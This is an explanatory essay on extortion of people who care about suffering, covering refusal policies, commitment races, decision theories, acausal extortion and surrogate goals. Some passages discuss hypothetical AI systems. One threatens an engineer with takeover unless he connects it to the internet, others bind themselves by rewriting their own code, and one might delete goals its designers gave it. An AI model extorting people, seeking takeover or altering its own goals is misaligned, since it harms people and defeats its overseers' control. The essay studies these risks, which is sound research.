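The hens can fare worse when each person hopes that someone else will pay. Suppose the man writes to all ten people and promises to spare the hens if any one of them sends him 100. Paying costs her 100, while holding back costs her 250 if nobody else pays. The two options are equally good for her when there is a 40 per cent chance that none of the other nine will pay. If the ten decide independently and all reason this way, each pays with a probability of just under 10 per cent, and there is about a 36 per cent chance that nobody does. Since the man carries out half of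 the threats that people refuse, the average suffering is about 180 units. A person on her own would have paid, and the hens would have been spared. The man still collects about 97 on average, almost as much as the 100 he would get from one person alone, because sometimes more than one of the ten pays.

He would do worse by demanding 100 from each of them and sparing the hens only if all ten paid. Even if each of the other nine is 90 per cent likely to pay, the chance that they all do is only 39 per cent. Paying 100 for a 39 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 250 is not quite worth it. As Baumann points out, someone who gives in might see the threat carried out anyway because others refused.

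People's power matters as much as their number. If each of the ten could cost the man only 5, a threat against one of them would still earn him 45. A single prosecutor who cared about hens and could cost him 300 would be enough to stop him. Baumann says it matters how far your values overlap with those of powerful agents, not only how many people share them.

In the cases so far, people retaliate against the threat itself. If they retaliate only when the man starves the hens, paying him also protects him from retaliation. This can still deter a threatener who fears that the target will refuse to pay. Baumann gives Bob a second button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it when Alice presses hers, she stands to lose $2,500 instead of $500, and the ratio of her possible gain to her possible loss falls from 2 to 0.4. But Bob would then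 lose $11,000 instead of $10,000, so he has slightly more reason to pay her. Preparing to retaliate can also look just like preparing to threaten people, and it may make a conflict worse.

### Condemning the harm and condemning extortion

Neighbours who don't care about hens may still detest blackmail, and they could protect the one person in town who does care about hens. If the man can collect only 100 and each person who retaliates costs him 30, he loses money once four people retaliate. She therefore needs three such neighbours to join her, and none of them has to be persuaded that hens matter.

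Baumann distinguishes between disapproving of a specific threat and disapproving of extortion as a method. Disapproval of the method is particularly useful to people with unusual values, because most of the public may be indifferent to the harm itself. The company that hosted Save Toby defended the site by saying that eating a rabbit was legal. That defense addresses an objection to killing the rabbit, but not an objection to demanding money to spare it.

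Spreading disapproval of extortion also avoids the main drawback of spreading concern for suffering, because it doesn't give a threatener anything new to threaten. It should appeal to most people, because extortion destroys more than the threatener gains. Anyone who doesn't know whether they will make or receive threats in future therefore has an interest in making threats harder, unlike someone confident of only ever making them. Baumann warns that people may leave the work to others, as they do with other public goods, although the most vulnerable have the most reason to contribute.

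Disapproval of extortion may not cover threats made in retaliation, which many people consider legitimate. Suppose activists break into a farm and the farmer says he will stop feeding his hens if they come back. A neighbour who hates blackmail might take the farmer's side. Only someone who cares about the hens would object regardless of who started the quarrel. Disapproval of extortion and concern for the hens therefore cover different cases, and neither can fully replace the other.

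*Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay from Forethought, considers whether groups with different values could bargain their way to a very good future. According to the essay, it is not obvious that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. One obstacle is presumably that extortion is hard to tell from trade.

### What could modest concern achieve?

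Supporters of advocacy claim as its main benefit that even mild concern could prevent a good deal of incidental suffering. Baumann thinks it plausible that further concern would bring diminishing returns. Technology might make the early gains easier to achieve by satisfying many values at once, as cultured meat could. But the concern has to include every being that can suffer. Most people care about dogs and cats but do nothing to help farmed animals, and Baumann thinks the neglect of wild animals and digital minds is even worse.

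If he is right about diminishing returns, the most useful kind of concern may also be fairly hard to exploit. Someone with w = 0.05 would pay at most 25 to save the hens. A hundred such people would together pay up to 2,500, but the man would have to collect it from each of them, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Their government could pay on their behalf, but it could also send the police after him. If the hundred people got a law passed against starving hens, perhaps with ordinary farms in mind, it would also make his threat riskier to carry out.

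A small group with stronger concern might achieve something similar by bargaining. Forethought suggests that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it is cheap, the minority who do care could pay for large improvements. But it recognises that the same indifference would help an extortioner, and adds that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to make threats themselves. These people could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat, and on a suffering-focused view those resources might have prevented a lot of suffering.

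*Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) argues that promoting concern for suffering is unusually robust because supporters can change their plans as they learn more. The book quotes Brian Tomasik's example of a campaign against climate change. If a warmer climate turned out to mean less suffering overall, the campaign would have done harm, whereas people who had come to care about suffering could switch to something else. They could also learn about extortion and prepare for it. But money and influence that supporters can easily redirect are also easy for an extortioner to use.

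Vinding would rather promote concern for suffering than moral concern for more kinds of beings, partly because wider concern might lead people to create more beings, some with miserable lives. But people who give suffering a very high priority may be easier to extort than people who are generally fond of animals, unless they are as hard-headed as the activist described earlier.

### What would a comparison need?

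Suppose a campaign would prevent a million units of incidental suffering and also slightly change the chance that someone carries out a threat causing a billion units. If it raises that chance by more than one in a thousand, the campaign does more harm than good. If it lowers the chance by one in a thousand, it does twice as much good as it seemed to. For a threat that would cause a trillion units, a change of one in a million has the same effect.

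To make the comparison with real numbers, we would need to know how much incidental suffering each new supporter prevents and how many threats she attracts or deters. We would also need to know how often targets refuse, how often threateners then carry out their threats, and how much suffering results.

The first of these is the easiest to study, at least for animals alive today, because researchers can count the animals that a welfare law covers and track how their treatment changes, but it is still hard to say how much one supporter contributed. Vinding cites a large survey in which roughly a third of people said that minimising suffering should be the main aim of a future civilisation, which was the most common answer. Far fewer people devote much of their time or money to it, and Vinding thinks the most promising advocacy may be helping people act on the concern they already have. In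 the model, a person who moves from agreeing in a survey to making large donations doesn't increase the number of people who care, but she would now give up more to stop a threat.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many threats a new supporter attracts or deters, or even good evidence of whether new supporters raise or lower the number of threats. The ransom studies can't provide such an estimate. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* leaves the case of many threateners and many targets with different values for further research. Forethought says that public writing on threats is very limited and that it has not looked into the subject closely itself. It also notes that researchers are reluctant to spread their work on threats, so better estimates might exist in private.

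In the example, the most exposed person is the one with money and no allies. Each ally willing to retaliate makes her safer, as long as the man can't reach the ally's money too. That favours persuading people who can punish threats, such as legislators and prosecutors, before persuading rich donors. Baumann suggests combining advocacy with work on technology by influencing the values of the people who shape it. Those people might be able to make threats of suffering harder to carry out, but they would also have much that a threatener wanted.

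## Can those who care protect themselves by refusing to give in?

If the man with the hens were certain that the charity would refuse, he would have no reason to threaten it. Making the threat costs him 5, and carrying it out half the time costs another 10 on average, so he would expect to lose 15 and gain nothing. The charity's staff could then care deeply about hens, and say so, without attracting his threats.

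Refusing becomes difficult when a letter arrives anyway. The man has already bought the hens, so refusing can now only discourage later threats, and it puts a thousand hens at risk.

### What giving in costs later

Let R stand for the cost of the later threats that giving in invites. The target now gives in when

q·w·H > D + R

With a demand of 100 and a credibility of 0.5, a target with w = 0.5 would give up 250 to escape the threat, so refusing is better for her once R exceeds 150. A target with w = 5 would give up 2,500, so R has to exceed 2,400. She would need to expect 25 more demands before refusing made sense, compared with two for the first target, and few people would expect that many. So the people who care most find refusal hardest to justify when they consider each letter separately.

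This assumes that the later threats cost her only money. Suppose instead that her payment encourages other people to threaten other charities, and that each of those threats causes 400 units of suffering on average, as in the earlier example where one target in five gave in. At w = 5, each new threat is as bad for her as losing 2,000, so two of them make refusing better. At w = 0.5, one is enough. Someone who cares a great deal about suffering therefore has nearly as much reason to refuse as anyone else, if she counts the later victims. But she can only guess at those victims, while she already knows about the thousand hens in the letter.

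R can also be close to zero. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a hypothetical AI that wants an engineer to connect it to the internet. The AI threatens that if he refuses, it will try to take over the world some other way and will kill him if it succeeds. The engineer is unlikely to face such a demand twice, so he gains little by discouraging the next one.

Several extortionists might threaten the same person, each trying to make a larger threat than the last. She couldn't satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks that such contests would go badly for the extortionists too. Giving in to one of them achieves little while the others are still threatening her, which makes a general policy of refusal more attractive.

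### Deciding before the letter comes

The calculation is different before anyone has made a threat. If the target always pays, she loses 100 per threat. If she always refuses, she loses 250 at w = 0.5 for each threat that still arrives, so the policy is worthwhile if it prevents more than 60 per cent of threats. At w = 5 the loss is 2,500, and the policy has to prevent more than 96 per cent. That is demanding, but she might achieve it if threateners believed she would refuse. Once a threat has arrived, she can no longer prevent it, and she again has to compare 2,500 with 100 + R.

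She therefore has a reason to bind herself before anyone threatens her. One way is to announce publicly that she will never give in, so that she loses credibility if she does. If nothing else discourages her from paying, she has to value that credibility at more than 150 when w = 0.5 and more than 2,400 when w = 5. A charity might value its reputation for firmness at 150, but it would have to value it very highly to let the hens starve at w = 5. A contract that makes her forfeit a large sum to somebody else if she gives in would be more convincing than an announcement, as long as she couldn't quietly cancel it.

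*Ultimatum game* (2023) notes that standard game theory treats a player's declaration that she will reject low offers as a non-credible threat, even though real players often reject them. Anger at unfair treatment may make such a threat credible, as a binding contract would. But a player who rejects an insulting offer sacrifices only her own money, whereas the charity's staff would be risking the hens, so compassion would give them a reason to give in despite their anger.

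A policy of refusal can also prevent useful bargains. A charity that vows never to pay people who keep hens in bad conditions can't make a deal with a farmer who would have kept them that way even with no prospect of payment. A stricter vow makes such mistakes harder to correct.

### What if the threatener commits first?

The man can bind himself too. If he has staked 30 on starving the hens after a refusal, and the target finds out before she has committed herself, she pays 100 to avoid a sure loss worth 500 to her. If she commits first and he finds out, he doesn't write. The table shows the results for a target with w = 0.5, ignoring later threats.

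| Who has committed | He gains | She loses | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target, and he knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the threatener, and she knows it | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Both, without knowing about each other | −25 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each party would like to be the only one who has committed, which leads to the commitment race mentioned earlier. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that judge every action by its expected consequences and ignore how they came to face the choice. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to lose.

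Who commits first depends on how much each side has learned about the other when it decides, not necessarily on who decides earlier. A target who studies an extortionist carefully may discover that he has already committed to carrying out his threat, and then giving in looks sensible. She might have done better to commit to refusing without finding out. The extortionist can reason the same way, so both have an incentive to decide while they know too little.

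Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different standard rules for dividing the gains from a bargain, and each regards a demand for more than its own rule allows as bullying. When they meet years later, neither intends extortion, but each makes a demand that it considers reasonable and the other treats as bullying, and neither can back down from all-out war. Kokotajlo adds that if people built an AI with good values and it became trapped in fights like this, they might wish they had built one that only wanted paperclips.

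Kokotajlo argues that clever agents could still end up in disaster even if they saw it coming. They would want to wait and think, but the advantage of moving first would push them to commit before they had thought enough. Serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but AIs might behave differently. People can't bind themselves for life just by deciding to. For example, a friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit to it. An AI might be able to bind itself by changing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

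Better ways to make commitments could help both sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that earns trust by committing to erase any private information it receives. The same ability could make extortion easier and leave nobody able to back down from a dangerous confrontation.

A target who commits to refusing may still be threatened. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) points out that the argument that a sensible threatener will leave her alone assumes he will adapt to her policy while she refuses to adapt to his. The threatener may instead decide not to look at her policy, because he believes enough targets give in to threateners who won't back down. DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

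The problem can be harder to solve than it first appears. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days. The revised version makes the more modest claim that if both sides race and their demands conflict a little, the proposed solution could keep that conflict from becoming a disaster.

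Baumann describes an argument that a target can benefit from being worse at prediction than the threatener. Suppose an AI can read a person's intentions perfectly but she can't read the AI's. If she firmly resolves to refuse, the AI will know. If the AI resolves to carry out its threat, she can't verify it, so its resolve has less influence on her. But she would have to be able to keep her resolution with the victims in front of her. Baumann regards it as an open question whether better prediction on both sides would favour the threatener or the target. Surrogate goals, discussed in the next section, aim to reduce the harm done when neither side backs down, rather than to help the target commit first.

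### Does retaliation help?

Bob's counterthreat, described earlier, raises Alice's potential loss from $500 to $2,500. Suppose she always presses her button after a refusal. Without the counterthreat, she profits on average if the chance that Bob will pay her $1,000 is more than one in three. With it, the chance must exceed 71 per cent. The counterthreat does not deter her if she is sure that he will pay.

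Bob's threat to retaliate must also be credible. Once Alice has destroyed his money, pressing his own button would cost him another $1,000 and recover nothing, so he is in the same position Alice was in after he refused. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, presumably because they feel justified.

If deterrence fails and both press their buttons, everyone is worse off. The damage is $13,500, compared with $10,500 when only Alice can press one. In Baumann's terms, the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice falls from 20 to 4.4, mostly because Alice now has more to lose. This makes the threat less attractive.

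People who care about suffering have to be particularly careful about how they retaliate. A charity that answered the man by threatening animals he loved would add to the suffering it wanted to prevent, and might have to carry out the threat. Going to court to take away his hens would be much better, since that would cost him money and rescue the hens. If the engineer in Baumann's example can switch the AI off, he too can retaliate without adding to the suffering, although the AI might claim that a later version would take revenge.

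### Giving in at random

A target who always refuses does badly whenever a threatener hasn't heard about her policy or has already committed to carrying out his threat. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin proposes that she give in some of the time, but not often enough to make threats worthwhile.

Samin takes the idea from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky and explains it with the Ultimatum Game. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and the first offers the second only $4. If the second player accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer an even split. She still gets $4 most of the time. If he offers $1, she accepts slightly less than five times in nine.

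The results are even better in a game of Chicken. In Samin's example, a driver gets 5 if the other swerves, an average of 2 if they agree on a fair arrangement, and −100 if they crash. If the other driver has committed to going straight, you can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave him worse off on average than if he had cooperated, whereas if you never swerved, you would crash every time.

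This method works much less well for the hens. The man loses on average by making threats if the chance of her giving in is below about 0.14. Suppose she gives in 13 per cent of the time, so that he loses an average of 0.7 per letter. She still has to refuse 87 per cent of the threats that reach her, and he carries out half of those. The average suffering is therefore 435 units per threat, compared with 500 if she always refuses. Giving in at random works well in Chicken because a crash is so bad for the other driver, whereas starving the hens does the man little harm.

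The target also has to know the extortionist's expenses. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the well-known oddity that, in games where players randomise, each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs. Samin's method has the same feature. With the cheaper victims considered earlier, the cutoff is 0.02. A target who believed the higher figures and gave in 13 per cent of the time would be paying the extortionist about 11 per letter on average, so he has a reason to exaggerate his expenses. A larger demand also lowers the cutoff, to about 0.07 if he asks for 200. Samin recommends refusing outright if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, and choosing a safely low probability of giving in if you know a little.

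The man could also write again about the same hens. If she gives in 13 per cent of the time and treats each letter separately, he has about an even chance of getting paid within five letters. Samin proposes ruling out further bargaining after a random refusal. But a commenter pointed out that people sometimes have honest reasons for coming back with a better offer, and it is hard to tell those from a tactic. Another asked how anyone could use the method without being accused of gambling with lives. A charity whose staff rolled dice over a thousand hens would have to defend that decision, and if they rolled the dice in private, a threatener could not verify the odds.

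Samin's method is meant only for threats. A bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage isn't threatening you in this sense, because it would want the house or the money whether or not you could be frightened. A falling boulder isn't a threat either, so you should get out of its way. But if somebody rolled the boulder because he expected you to move, Samin would treat it as a threat. The two hen farms differ in the same way, and people who want money have every reason to make their threats look like things they would do anyway.

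One reply to Samin questioned whether the method would prevent threats. The target hopes to shape the threatener's behaviour by sticking to a policy that doesn't depend on the threatener's policy, but the threatener can try the same thing on the target. The commenter thought cooperation between targets might reduce threats but other factors could increase them.

### What do theories of rational choice recommend?

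Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who has made no arrangements in advance should refuse. Suppose the letter has arrived, she can meet the demand, and nobody will ever know what she did, so R is zero.

Under causal decision theory, she should pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the theory as choosing the action with the best causal effect, and refusing can't change the fact that the man has already written. But if the threatener also follows the theory and can't commit in advance to carrying out his threat, she can ignore him, just as Bob could ignore Alice in the one-shot game.

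Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the action that would be the best news. Baumann notes that this can favour refusal, because being someone who refuses is evidence that threateners will predict the refusal and stay away. But the evidence is much weaker once she is holding the letter. She already knows that this man wrote to her, so refusing can't be good news about whether he would. It might still be good news about other threateners, if they expect her to behave the same way with them.

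Under an updateless theory, she should follow the policy that would have looked best before she knew about the letter. Suppose the man can predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether she would pay, and writes only if he predicts that she would. If her policy is to pay, he writes 95 per cent of the time and she loses 95 on average. If her policy is to refuse, he writes only when he predicts wrongly, 5 per cent of the time, and at w = 0.5 she loses 12.5 on average. She should therefore refuse, even after the letter arrives. But at w = 5 she would lose 125 on average by refusing, so she should pay. The more someone cares, the less likely updateless reasoning is to favour refusal.

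Functional decision theory is closely related. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe it as asking which output of your decision-making procedure, rather than which physical action, would lead to the best outcome. They present it as a generalisation of the updateless theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to Fiona, an agent considering a blackmail letter. When she imagines refusing, she imagines a world in which the blackmailer predicted her refusal and never sent the letter. So she refuses, and blackmailers who can predict this leave her alone.

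A philosopher who had reviewed that paper for a journal found this advice insane. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who will reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not infallible, and you will never be in this position again. The paper argues that you should surely pay, because even if people who refuse receive fewer threats, you have already received yours. The reviewer accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better, but over whole lives, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, academic decision theorists mostly haven't taken the theory seriously, although many people in the online rationalist community do.

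The reviewer suggests a simpler way to make someone refuse, by changing what she wants. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit to her can refuse without any new theory of rationality. This works less well for the target of the hens letter, because someone who thinks nothing matters more than preventing suffering could hardly let a thousand hens starve to protect her dignity. For her to refuse, her pride would have to be worth more than 150 to her at w = 0.5, and more than 2,400 at w = 5.

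In practice, the theories may differ less than these examples suggest. DiGiovanni points out that a follower of causal decision theory can also commit in advance to refusing, because the commitment causes threateners to expect a refusal. The disagreement matters mostly when she has had no chance to commit. Updateless reasoning also doesn't end the race to commit. If both sides ignore whatever would weaken their bargaining position, including each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken as if neither could see the other.

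Baumann suggests that an updateless agent could reason that, before it knew its position in the world, it was as likely to receive threats as to make them. If it also thought that other agents' choices were correlated with its own, it might decide never to extort anyone, even when extortion would pay. This offers no protection against a threatener who doesn't reason that way.

### Threats attributed to future agents

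Some people worry that a future AI could pressure people living today, without contacting them, by punishing them later for how they responded to the thought of it. This is usually called acausal extortion, because the influence is supposed to work through each side's reasoning about the other instead of through cause and effect. In the best-known version, Roko's basilisk, an AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it.

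A threat of this kind depends entirely on the policy of the person thinking about it. The man with the hens at least posts a letter, and may not know beforehand how the charity will respond. The future AI sends no letter, so its threat is worthwhile only if a person is willing to act on something she has imagined. If she would carry on with her life regardless, the AI would gain nothing from making the threat, and punishing her would only use up resources.

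*Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation of why the idea fails. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change the past. Some theories of rational choice, including one of Yudkowsky's own, allow agents to cooperate without such a causal link. But this requires each agent to know a lot about how the other makes decisions, and Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

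He also observed that the AI would do better to let people believe in the punishment without carrying it out. People today can't check which it will do, so they have no reason to treat the threat as credible. One commenter wondered whether the AI might still carry out the punishment if that made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. But what people do now can depend only on what they expect now, and a vague idea of a future AI doesn't accurately predict its behaviour.

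The post says that about once a month, a new user worried about the idea contacts LessWrong, the forum where it first appeared. More explanation seldom reassures these users, because they keep looking for an exception that nobody has addressed. The post advises them to stop trying to settle the question, spend time on something else, get enough sleep, exercise and company, and see a therapist or doctor if the thoughts persist. The writer knows roughly a hundred people who take the underlying theory seriously, and says they aren't worried about extortion and mostly get on with their lives.

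Another commenter agreed that such extortion probably doesn't work between AI systems and humans, but worried about what might happen once advanced AI exists, since AI systems might predict each other far better than people can. That is a question for the designers of such systems, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to obey a threat today that hasn't been made.

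## Can threats be turned away from suffering onto something harmless?

In the model, starving the hens after a refusal costs the man 20. Suppose the charity could convince him that seeing him burn 20 in banknotes would upset it just as much. He could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting his 100, and carrying out the threat would harm no hens. In the example where one target in five gives in, he would still make 7 per threat on average, but the average suffering would fall from 400 units to zero.

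The charity's new dislike of burning money is a surrogate goal, a goal that an agent adds to draw threats away from what it originally cared about, and that can be frustrated without harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Unlike a commitment to refuse, which is meant to prevent threats, a surrogate goal is meant to make the threats that still come harmless when they fail.

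### The platinum sphere

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who wants to make money but cares more about staying alive. Someone could get money out of her by threatening to kill her. To prepare for this, she changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If U stands for what she cared about before and V for her aversion to the sphere, her new goal is U + V. The threatener can now threaten to make a sphere unless she pays. If she refuses and he makes it, she is appalled, but she is still alive, and nothing terrible has happened by the standards of U.

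Someone with a surrogate goal can still lose her money, because ideally she pays to stop the threatener from making the harmless sphere whenever she would have paid to save her life. The threatener may also become more powerful with what he takes from her. Baumann offers surrogate goals as a solution only to the danger that someone carries out a terrible threat, and suggests combining them with other defences.

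People would probably find it hard to change their goals on purpose, so Baumann mainly has AI systems in mind. Suppose an AI system controls a lot of money and has learned what humans value by observing them. Another system might extort it by threatening to kill people. The first system's designers could give it a surrogate goal from the start.

### What does a surrogate goal have to do?

The woman's dislike of the sphere must not distract her from her other goals. Platinum spheres of that size are very rare, so she can forget about them until someone makes a threat. She could also arrange to dislike a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. She would then have to recognise threats reliably, and the example of the two hen farms showed how hard it is to tell threats from trade.

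The new goal also has to be separate from the old one. If she had chosen to care about preventing murder in general, killing her would violate both goals at once. Even with the sphere, a threatener who wanted to put the most pressure on her could threaten to make it and kill her too. Baumann suggests that her horror should grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants to increase the pressure can threaten to make a bigger one instead.

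The threatener has to believe her as well. If he thinks the sphere is a trick, he will threaten her life, and she is no worse off than if she had never changed. If she only pretended to fear the sphere, she could refuse to pay and lose nothing, but he might see through the pretence. Once she really fears the sphere, she has a strong reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. This defence requires publicity, because a surrogate goal can't deflect a threat if the threatener doesn't know about the goal.

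Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with leaving a person's other goals alone. We learn what people value largely by watching what they do. A woman who looks both ways before crossing the road shows that she wants to live, but if she never thinks about platinum spheres, others have little reason to believe she fears them. She could prove it by spending money to fight the spheres, but she would then have less for the things she originally wanted. Designers of AI systems might avoid this conflict by making the systems' goals open to inspection.

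Finally, the change should leave threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them less profitable, threateners might punish her to discourage such changes, and they would target her life, because that is what she cares about while she is deciding. She will lose more to extortion if the change makes threats more profitable. This balance is hard to get right, as the banknotes show. The man no longer has to buy hens, so making the threat might cost him 1 instead of 5. He would then break even on average if 10 per cent of targets gave in, down from 14 per cent. The charity could roughly restore the balance by minding only if he burned 30. But a farmer who already owns hens would find it cheaper to starve them than to burn 30. The change may also attract people who would never starve a hen but would be willing to threaten to burn money.

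### What if the threatener knows his costs and the target doesn't?

Baumann (2019) models this difficulty in *Surrogate goals and private information*. The threatener knows how much he would lose by carrying out each threat, including the damage to his reputation, but the target can only guess. He threatens the surrogate goal instead of her original goal only if he would lose less by carrying out that threat. She can make this more likely by choosing a surrogate he would lose little by attacking. But a threatener who loses little by going ahead can hold out for more, so she gives up more when they bargain.

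In Baumann's example, the threatener's costs for the original threat and the surrogate threat vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two costs are equal on average, he picks the surrogate half the time, and the formulas give the target an average bargaining loss of 0.28 when the threat is fully credible. If the surrogate's cost to him is lower by 2 on average, he picks it 92 per cent of the time and her loss rises to 1.03. If threateners carry out one threat in ten, the lower-cost surrogate is better for her than the equal-cost one when the original harm would be a loss to her of more than about 18 in the same units.

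Threats of extreme suffering would be far above that level for anyone who cares about such suffering. So the more a target cares, the more worthwhile a surrogate goal becomes and the harder it is to justify refusing. However, the model assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal.

### Would the agent change its goals again?

Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea while considering how to keep an AI system away from the worst outcome in V, its complete description of human values. The engineers could add a second part, W, to the system's goal, under which the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If an error reversed the goal, the system would fill the universe with worthless paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone trying to extort the system would threaten to produce the paper instead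 of the worst outcome in V.

Yudkowsky rejects this patch because the system would have an incentive to drop the goal it was given. As Baumann explains the problem, an agent that truly dreads the paper has the same reason to protect itself that its designers had. It might add a third thing to dread more than the paper, or delete W.

Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to leaving its goals alone, for instance by caring about keeping them. But it might later discover a good reason to change them. His other reply seems better. An updateless agent, which follows whatever policy looked best in advance, can keep its original goals and act as though it minded the paper when someone threatens to produce it. It then has no reason to protect itself from the paper. However, the threatener has to believe that an agent which doesn't mind the paper will still give in to prevent it.

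Baumann also considers choosing a surrogate goal so that frustrating it would do good. The charity could treat a donation to a hen sanctuary as a catastrophe, so that the man would threaten to donate. Baumann admits that this version seems particularly brittle.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country would invade an unarmed neighbour, so both commissions raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

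The parliaments could agree that neither country will raise an army, and tell their commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war. They might do this by cutting the commissioners' pay. In each cell of the table, Aliceland's result comes first.

| What the commissions do | Result with armies | How the commissions score the result without armies | What the countries get without armies |
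|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers either way, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a diplomatic row replaces the war. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert one time in four. War would then break out one time in sixteen without the agreement, and the agreement would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't have to know these odds or agree about them, which matters because each might expect the other side to back down, and then no fixed division of the desert would satisfy both.

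The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they would play the same way if that option didn't exist. The second is that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament's instructions must also apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. Otherwise, Bobbesia could raise an army and take the desert.

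With a surrogate goal, only the target changes its goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a one-sided change can sometimes work. In their example, one player's robot has an incentive to steal from a resource that the other player's robot manages, so the second robot imposes costly checks. The first player can forbid its robot to steal and adjust the robot's goals so that it otherwise makes the same choices as before. The checks are then no longer worthwhile, and both players gain.

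Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players use money as well. In a game of Chicken where each driver would lose 9 in a crash, the drivers instead write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper. If both write "dare", they together pay an outsider 24, then settle up between themselves so that each is exactly as badly off as after a crash. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, that right is worth two thirds of a unit, which the drivers split. They have the same reasons to be careful as before, but they gain the sale price and nobody gets hurt.

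This scheme works in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed, but it assumes that they can replace any harm with an equivalent payment and can always afford it. Someone who would give up everything she owned to prevent torture can't promise to pay an equivalent sum when a negotiation fails. Such schemes may therefore suit commercial disputes better than threats of extreme suffering.

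### Would anyone still take the threat seriously?

In *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021), Vojta Kovařík argues that we can't judge surrogate goals by looking at a single threat, and that we also need to know whether the parties will meet again, what they know about each other, and whether they have had time to adapt.

Kovařík's main objection is that surrogate goals make conflict less harmful but depend on everyone treating it as seriously as before. The charity's staff know that no hens will starve, so they are tempted to stop paying people who threaten to burn money. If they stop, the man goes back to threatening hens. Threateners may also become bolder once carrying out a threat hurts nobody. Kovařík therefore doubts that working out the details would prevent most threats from doing harm. He expects surrogate goals to achieve roughly what agents could already achieve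 by making contracts and being fairly open with each other. He still thinks the idea will work in some settings and is worth studying.

A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk treats the same problem as a form of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It considers two tests that an agent could pass to reassure the other side:

- It makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the agreement.
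- It makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not join.

An AI system that demands 60 per cent of a resource in either case passes the first test. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known it couldn't count on a safety net. The Center isn't sure whether agents need to pass the second test.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which the Center cites, represents agents as programs that respond to each other. It adds a step called renegotiation, in which new programs replace the outcome with something better for both agents if the original programs would end in conflict. The paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. In the Center's example, two AI systems are bargaining over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands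 half the influence. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they still make these demands, but when the demands clash, both try to seize control without using the device.

Under the paper's conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The agents must commit independently, be able to check how the other program would have behaved in different circumstances, and expect that anyone who refuses to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. The Center hopes to relax these assumptions.

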